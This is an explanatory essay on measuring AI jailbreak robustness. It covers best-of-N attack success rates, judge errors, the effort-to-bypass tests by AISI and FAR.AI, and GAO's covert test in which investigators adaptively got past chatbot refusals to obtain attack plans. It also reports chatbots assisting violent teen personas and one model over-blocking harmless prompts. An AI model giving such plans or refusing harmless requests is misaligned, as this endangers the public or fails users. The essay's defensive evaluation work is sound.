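Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two rates estimate must be worth comparing. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would not show which drug is better, even with more patients. The second condition is measurement validity, the extent to which a test measures what researchers say it measures.

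One published study of attack methods compared two success rates that measured different things. It reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. For the established method, the researchers generated one answer to each harmful request after preparing the attack. For their own, they generated 392 answers, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted the attack as successful if that answer was harmful. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new method may have been better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

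A test lacks measurement validity if its prompts don't match its stated subject. Another study used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even without an attack, the models' answers counted as violations between 31% and 52% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that answering only one of them would clearly break it. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Several only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden. A high score on such prompts could mean that the model was unsafe or that it was answering reasonable questions.

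Comparisons between categories of harm are reliable only if the prompts are equally difficult. If a model fails more often on prompts about crime than on prompts about hate speech, the crime prompts may have been harder to refuse.

### One try or fifty

Researchers usually calculate "attack success rate" as the share of goals that an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the attacker can try several times for each goal and needs to succeed only once, the rate rises with the number of tries.

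If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent tries all fail is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Reported success rates of 2% and 64% could therefore describe the same attack on the same model.

This calculation assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve. Real goals vary in difficulty, and that matters a great deal. The following invented cases all have the same success rate on a single try.

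| How success is spread across goals | Success rate with one try | Success rate if any of 50 tries counts |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance per try | 2% | 64% |
| Half the goals have a 4% chance, and the rest have none | 2% | 44% |
| Two goals in 100 always succeed, and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated this effect using 100 harmful prompts and Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023. Earlier researchers had reported that changing the settings for how randomly a model chooses its words made the model much easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 49 settings but generated 49 answers to each prompt at every setting, to separate the effect of randomness from the effect of repeated tries.

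A single try against the larger chat model succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. Greater randomness made success less likely on many prompts but raised the chance on others from almost zero to slightly more, and over 49 tries those small chances often produced a success. The earlier result came mainly from combining random settings with repeated tries. This doesn't fully explain the results for every model, because the smaller chat model's single-try rate rose with randomness.

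Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the percentages are weak evidence about them, but the same effect can appear in any test that counts the best of several tries. It can also make a sophisticated attack look more impressive than it is. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with very random sampling, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is not exact, but a new attack should count as an advance only if it beats simple repetition.

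In Anthropic's more recent tests of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, so the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable ones.

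The 0.56% is the relevant figure for an attacker with one chance at an unfamiliar target, but the third of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeded matters more if the attacker can practise on the same target without being caught. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. The attacker in Anthropic's test had trained on earlier models, so one trained on Claude Opus 5 itself might have done better.

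Allowing repeated tries can change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One succeeded less often than the other on a single try, but more often when each was allowed fifteen.

Feng and colleagues also developed a way to forecast the results of many tries from a smaller number. They estimate how the chance of success varies across goals, then calculate how quickly further tries will achieve the remaining ones. In their model, the share of goals not yet achieved is proportional to the number of tries raised to a negative power. If 40% of goals remain after 100 tries and the power is −0.3, then 40% × 10<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 20%, would remain after 1,000 tries. If every goal were equally easy to achieve, almost none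 would remain by then.

Using 100 tries per goal, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Such forecasts could spare developers a lot of testing. They apply only to the same combination of attack, model, judge and goals, so they cannot predict how well an attacker with a new idea would do.

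### Errors by the judge

Researchers with thousands of answers to score usually rely on an AI judge, as Microsoft does. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: it may miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. The success rate that it reports will be, on average,

(share of harmful answers it catches × true success rate) + (share of harmless answers it flags × (1 − true success rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models appear to differ. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against both, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% but wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the model looks much less safe.

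Judges can disagree enough to reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored as successful 24% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Wrongly flagged answers inflate the attack success rate most when attackers have many tries. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge flags 1% of its harmless ones, researchers who allow 100 tries per goal and count a single flag as success will report an attack success rate of about 63%.

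*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in a study of four open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Researchers collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. The attack that relied most on repeated tries had looked strongest against one model, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for wrongly flagged answers.

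The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study had left out every answer that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals, so the sample consisted largely of difficult cases and the result does not show that automated judges are useless in general. The study also could not measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed, because those were left out too. It is still strong evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may not hold for answers to attacks. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

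Researchers can correct a reported rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends such a correction, which amounts to solving the formula above for the true rate. For the second model, the reported rate was 60%, and the judge flagged 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%, which matches the true rate.

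To learn these error rates, people must label a sample of answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that labelling one model's answers and reusing the results to correct another's score can do more harm than no correction. In a test on exam questions, a correction shared between two models made the more accurate one look worse, with apparently high statistical confidence. The risk is greatest when the judge is poor, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. Unlike exam answers, which can be marked right or wrong, labels for harmful content depend on the definition chosen. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked.

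### What a well-specified test can establish

Chouldechova and colleagues' requirements apply when someone uses attack success rates to compare models, attacks or safeguards. A team that is only looking for new problems doesn't need to calculate a success rate.

Suppose a developer has built a new filter and wants to know whether it cuts the success rate of a certain type of attack from 1% to 0.5%. The developer would first define success and choose harmful goals that represent its concerns. It would then test the old and new versions with the same attacks and the same number of tries, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version separately. Kaur calculates that the test would need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance would be about 23%.

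A positive result from the larger test would be good evidence that the filter works against that type of attack. It would not show how well the filter would work against an attacker who switched to another type, which is one reason some testers measure how much effort a bypass takes. If the goals and attacks also matched those in real use, the developer could estimate how often such attacks would succeed after release.

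Few developers publish enough detail for outsiders to make these judgements. Kaur examined nine public reports on leading models and found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even precise figures can be incomplete. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 said that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. But testers had generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the report did not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can work out the failure rate per prompt, but not how often a person who sent one of those prompts would have received a harmful response.

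## How much effort a bypass takes: tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI

If skilled testers can eventually break every model, a pass-or-fail result won't distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one. Some testers instead measure how much expert time or money it takes to defeat the safeguards. Safes have been rated this way for decades. A TL-30 rating, for example, means that the safe's door withstood 30 minutes of attack by professional testers with common tools, not that a burglar could never open it. Measuring effort also suits the Microsoft red team's goal of making attacks cost more than they are worth.

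Testers usually measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of requests. Someone who needs help with every stage of a long project can keep asking questions with a universal jailbreak, while a trick that produces a single answer may be little use to them.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation founded in November 2023. Its roughly 100 staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team poses as attackers and reports the weaknesses it finds to developers so they can fix them. AISI has no regulatory power and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

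AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, by asking both for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model. Bypassing the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

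AISI credits the progress to better safety training, extra monitoring of conversations and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. But the 40-fold figure compares only two tests, and AISI does not name the models, so outsiders cannot judge how typical they were. Luck also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak, so another expert might have needed three hours or twenty.

The ten minutes also exclude the time someone else had already spent finding the public weakness, so part of the 40-fold gap comes from the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. If someone published the seven-hour attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, unless the developer fixed the weakness first.

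AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance does not establish whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

Biological misuse is among the harms that developers guard against most heavily. AISI found that the same model could be much easier to break when the harmful requests concerned something else. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that a bypass took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the one between AISI's two models.

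Protection differed between categories of request, partly because developers build some monitoring systems to catch only one category, and partly because a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without frustrating honest users. Protection was also uneven within categories, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Protection against other kinds of misuse may have improved since then. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, far longer than the ten minutes in the earlier test. The two results come from different models and different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

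Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to Davies. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and turn off any separate filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that people already have.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

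### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched a public leaderboard in July 2026 to compare developers, which AISI's trends report was not meant to do. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

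The researchers tested each model through its developer's API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. They wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They also assembled 1,500 attacks by combining techniques, most of them publicly known. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500.

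Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. If an attack worked on at least half of a small sample of requests in one category, the team tried it on a larger sample. It then tested the attacks that passed this second stage on all 72 requests in that category, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
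|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The conditions were nearly identical. In the initial stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did less reasoning before answering. Less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break, so this difference cannot explain why they did better.

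Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly succeeded in the same categories where random search did well, so a low-effort automated search was a good guide to where these two models were weak.

AI judges scored the answers. FAR.AI staff checked 600 of them by hand and found that the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

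Missed successes matter most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. The judges missed a third of the successful biological attempts in the sample. If they missed a third for every attack, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate was evidently lower for some attacks, because the expert's set included ten universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the random search's failure to find any is weaker evidence of good protection than it appears.

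### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The headline costs are averages. The team divided its spending on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, it found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find one in a particular category. This imaginary attacker takes attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If fewer than half of the tries work, the attacker moves on. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 tries and stops searching once an attack succeeds at least 75% of the time. The expected cost is roughly

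price per try × average tries per attack × number of attacks tested before one passes.

Suppose that each try costs 10 cents, one attack in 20 survives the first eight tries, and one in 50 proves universal. The attacker makes eight tries with every attack and 95 more with each survivor, an average of 12.75 tries per attack. Testing 50 attacks would cost about $64. Without the quick check, the attacker would make 103 tries with each of the 50 and spend $515.

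The researchers also raised the estimate when successful attacks were close variants of one another, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

Under these assumptions, finding a universal jailbreak in any category except biology would cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay far more, up to $6,200 for cyberattacks with Gemini. The dollar figures depend heavily on the attacker's assumed behavior, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

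The researchers had no successes to average for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three to set a lower bound of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

That bound depends on how much FAR.AI searched. If the team had run twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. FAR.AI used this bound and the $58 for Grok 4.5 to claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold. The bound is about fifty times Gemini's $278.

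FAR.AI also overstated one result in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every category. According to the technical report, $58 was the average cost of an attack that was universal in at least one category, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak for that model.

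The estimates cover only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the attacker's time and the risk that a developer notices the attempts and closes the account. AISI's figures are in hours of expert work, so its seven hours can't be converted into a price on FAR.AI's scale.

### An attacker who adapts

FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such attacks are often the most effective on well-defended models, as the AI4I tests showed.

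This helps to explain how AISI could break every system it tested while FAR.AI found no way to bypass two of its four systems. Two months before FAR.AI's tests, AISI's experts had bypassed OpenAI's protections against hacking in about six hours. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A poor result shows that a model is vulnerable to low-effort, familiar attacks, but a good result is little evidence that it would withstand a skilled person who keeps trying.

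Better tools can also make an old estimate of the human effort needed for a bypass badly out of date, even when the safeguards have not become any weaker. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, where thousands of hours of human testing had found almost nothing.

Results can also change between versions of a model. Grok 4.5 resisted the expert's biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four categories it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

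### Google's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that the leaderboard did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety and security because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

FAR.AI's method does not rule out Shah's objection. The judges checked whether an answer was relevant, specific and detailed, but not whether it was correct or would help anyone cause harm, so $278 is not the price of a working weapon. But the objection does not explain why the same attacks, on the same requests, worked against Gemini and failed against two competitors.

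Developers have begun to propose ways to grade the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension in 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK, a cybersecurity news site, the scale has five levels, based on four factors: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already get from public sources, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's figures in dollars mainly measure how easy a jailbreak is to discover.

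*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a broader rating system in November 2026. The proposed system resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

A common scale would make Shah's objection easier to test, but someone would still have to assign the grades. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to outsiders' reports but dispute the severity of the findings and decide for themselves when to act. Gleave has a stake in this, since FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, but a company that grades jailbreaks of its own product has an obvious reason to be lenient.

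### Newer results

The models on FAR.AI's original leaderboard are no longer the newest. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes models released in November 2026. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse.

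If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking biological help would need about 34 attempts on average with GPT-6.2 Astra and 16 with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts vary in their chance of success, so these figures only roughly indicate the effort required. They are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's earlier models, because an attack can work once without working on most requests in a category.

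Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack anonymized models. In a contest in late November, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Models therefore still differ widely, but Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's costs are too different to show whether the gap has narrowed.

AISI's most recent cyber results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), do not show how much effort a bypass takes either. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the tests measured the models' capabilities rather than how hard they were to misuse.

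These measures of effort do not count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. SecurityBrief UK reported that Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break, sometimes blocks harmless prompts when its filters cannot determine whether they are safe. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, and on answering harmless ones.

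### What a delay is worth

A model that takes seven hours to break may do little to stop a determined attacker if another model with similar abilities takes ten minutes. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model can try others. How well safeguards protect the public therefore depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards among those that can give an attacker the help they want, and that may be an open-weight model.

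AISI still sees value in strong safeguards on the most capable models. Models with any given ability become cheaper to develop over time, so dangerous abilities will probably spread to less protected systems. If the leading models are hard to misuse in the meantime, governments and other defenders have more time to prepare. How much more depends on how quickly other developers catch up, which a test of one model's safeguards cannot measure.

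## What a harmful answer shows: the US government's covert test of four chatbots

AISI relies on developers' cooperation, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, did its testing in secret. In spring 2026, GAO investigators opened ordinary accounts with four chatbots and tried to get plans for terrorist attacks. All four eventually gave them a plan. GAO released the results on 18 November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, report GAO-27-108814.

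Secrecy made the test more realistic than most red teaming. The companies could not prepare for it, and the investigators tested the whole product, including its filters and account rules. But GAO tested only whether the chatbots would give harmful answers, which is the first of several steps toward a harmful event.

### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security or damage the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

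GAO then chose the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. It assigned two platforms to each scenario at random and labelled the results A to D, as the technology blog Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. GAO has not published which letter stands for which platform.

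Random assignment prevented the investigators from choosing a platform to suit a scenario. The test still doesn't allow a fair comparison of the companies, because the investigators tested each platform on only one scenario, and only once. A platform that produced a plan for attacking the grid might have refused in the bomb scenario.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new message on the last answer. They would end a test when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

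The prepared prompts failed, so a benchmark made up of them would have found no weaknesses in any of the four products. The weaknesses appeared only when people adapted to the products' answers, which is the advantage Ofcom claimed for red teaming over fixed tests.

### Refusals followed by plans

The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. Depending on the case, the platform refused a request, removed information or suspended the account. GAO says its investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, which it did not publish. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged viable.

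GAO's written report says that investigators "circumvented" the chatbots' safeguards, while Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said that the safeguards "failed", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. Both descriptions are accurate, because the safeguards detected dangerous requests but did not prevent the investigators from getting what they wanted.

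GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews. The experts it consulted included a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said experts had confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect. Few red teams check answers this thoroughly. FAR.AI's judges, for example, did not check whether answers were correct.

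The checks also found mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place. In another case, investigators visited a site and found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

GAO nevertheless called all four plans viable. Brinsa reports that a plan counted as viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. GAO was not predicting that the attack would succeed. The investigators did not build or attack anything, and GAO acknowledged that safety and lack of time had prevented it from verifying every step.

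The 12-hour figure covers the time it took to get a plan, but not the time it took to check it for errors. GAO needed specialists and site visits to do that. A real attacker without such help would have to spend longer checking the plan or risk acting on its mistakes.

### What four successes can prove

The test proves that people could defeat the safeguards of four widely used products after their release. The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, but that testing had not prevented this.

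The developers' red teaming may still have helped, since the safeguards stopped every prepared prompt and might have stopped fewer without it. GAO's test doesn't show whether the developers had missed these weaknesses or had known about them but hadn't managed to fix them.

GAO's results give little information about how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if only 5% of such attempts on a platform worked, GAO would have had a 5% chance of seeing its single attempt succeed. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, one success in one test therefore rules out only success rates below 5%.

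Combining the four tests gives a higher figure, but only under the generous assumptions that every platform had the same success rate and that the tests were independent. Four successes out of four would then imply, at 95% confidence, a rate of at least 47%, since 0.47<sup>4</sup> is about 0.05. The tests may not have been independent, because the investigators could have used what they learned from one in the next. According to The Stochastic Parrot, GAO noted that its sample was not statistically significant.

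Even a precise success rate for GAO's investigators would not apply to the public. Most users never ask for an attack plan, and some who do may give up after a refusal. The investigators posed as novices, but they had read published research on testing AI and were paid to keep trying. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### Old information, faster

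GAO says the information in the plans was not new. In its view, the platforms added speed by combining that information into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

The finding is less alarming in one respect, because the platforms did not reveal secrets. But assembling public information takes work, and some would-be attackers may lack the patience or skill to do it. A chatbot that assembles the information for them could help them even if every fact it supplies is already public.

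The evidence for the gain in speed is weaker than the evidence for the plans. All four of GAO's tests used AI, so GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine and a telephone. "Weeks or months" is GAO's estimate, and measuring the difference would take a controlled trial.

A chatbot that greatly shortens the research for an attack may not greatly shorten the whole plot. Suppose a plot takes six months, including six weeks of research. If a chatbot cut the research to one day, the plot would still take more than four and a half months. The time saved would matter more for an attack that needed little other preparation, or for someone who would otherwise have lost interest during the research.

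### From a plan to an attack

To turn a plan into an attack, a person has to decide to go ahead, obtain what the plan requires, make it work and avoid being caught. Brinsa points out that success would also depend on things the attacker can't control, such as the weather and the police.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people with violent intentions consult a chatbot, and 200 of them persist until they have a workable plan. Twenty try to carry it out, and four succeed. If three of those four would have succeeded without AI, the chatbot has given out 200 dangerous plans and caused one additional attack. GAO's test concerns only the step from 1,000 people to 200. It shows that this step is possible, but not how many people would manage it. The later steps could be easier or harder than in this example.

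One additional attack could kill many people, so the problem would matter even if the rate were low. But a government that wants to know how much safer stronger chatbot safeguards would make the public also needs to estimate the later steps.

Some safeguards also operate after the chatbot has answered. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's account after the test. On two other platforms, parts of the chat history disappeared the following day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. The investigators already had their plans by the time either happened. A company can still alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. GAO's test could not show whether such a referral would have come in time to stop an attack.

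Real cases give some idea of what happens after a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but they are hard to interpret. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, though the shootings might have happened anyway. It also mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with the help of an AI company's model.

Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, is preparing hearings on AI risks. She said that a terrorist could get a concrete plan from an AI platform in less than 12 hours, and GAO's results support this if the terrorist is as persistent and capable as the investigators. She also said that, unless Congress acts, it is only a matter of time before someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but GAO's test of chatbots can't confirm a forecast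 about what attackers will do.

### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said that it works to improve safety with each release, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained.

Google's point is fair, because GAO released its findings about seven months after the tests, and companies replace their models more often than that. But newer models are not necessarily better protected. Grok 4.5, for example, did no better than Grok 4.3 in four of FAR.AI's five categories. GAO would have to repeat its test on current products to find out whether they do better.

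Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also disputed the comparison between models, FedScoop reports. But it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously.

Outsiders also can't check the results as they could those of a published benchmark, because GAO withheld the prompts, the answers and the names of the platforms. Publishing them could have helped real attackers. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News. Its use of outside experts gives some assurance that it did not exaggerate the quality of the plans.

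In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Yet GAO counted the same conversations as a success for the attacker.

Both can be true, because OpenAI counted answers and GAO judged what its investigators had obtained by the end. An attacker needs only a few harmful answers, however many refusals come first. A plan can also include answers that are harmless on their own, such as a map. A reviewer who reads each answer separately may approve these and miss the plan they contribute to.

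According to Walsh, a company that FedScoop does not name gave a similar breakdown of more than 300 prompts. The company classed about a third of the results as benign answers and another third as refusals, and said that in other cases the model had steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old boy

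In late 2025, a few months before GAO's test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, ran a different kind of test with the news network CNN. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, including with advice on targets and weapons.

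The researchers based their scenarios on real kinds of attack in the US and Europe, including school shootings and stabbings, and invented users who signalled an interest in violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek wrote "Happy (and safe) shooting!" at the end of a conversation about choosing rifles.

Both studies tested ChatGPT and Gemini, but they differed in who the user appeared to be, how hard the testers tried and what counted as a harmful answer. Any of these differences could change the verdict on a product, so the studies did not necessarily measure the same danger.

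The apparent user matters because a chatbot can judge someone's intentions only from the conversation and perhaps some account details. If a boy shows an interest in violence and the chatbot helps him anyway, it has failed either to detect a warning sign or to act on it. Anthropic described GAO's investigators as getting their plans by deception. A chatbot may be unable to tell a convincing lie from an honest request, and Walsh said the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. Training a model to respond to obvious warnings would do little to solve that problem.

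Effort matters because GAO's investigators could keep trying until something worked, and they needed only one viable plan. All four platforms would have passed if the investigators had stopped after their prepared prompts. CCDH and CNN instead reported the share of responses that gave assistance, which extra attempts would not necessarily raise.

The results also depend on how each test defined harm. CCDH could count advice about a weapon as assistance even if it fell far short of the workable plan that GAO required. CCDH's headline figure depends on a cutoff as well, because it counts chatbots that assisted in more than half of their responses. A chatbot that assisted in 51% of responses would be counted and one that assisted in 49% would not, although the two would be almost equally risky.

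Two invented chatbots show how the tests could reach opposite conclusions.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Share of responses that assist an openly violent teenager | Result after hours of attempts by a deceptive adult |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses nearly all users who show violent intentions, but believes false explanations | 5% | Viable plan |
| Discusses weapons and locations with anyone, but never in enough detail for an attack | 70% | No viable plan |

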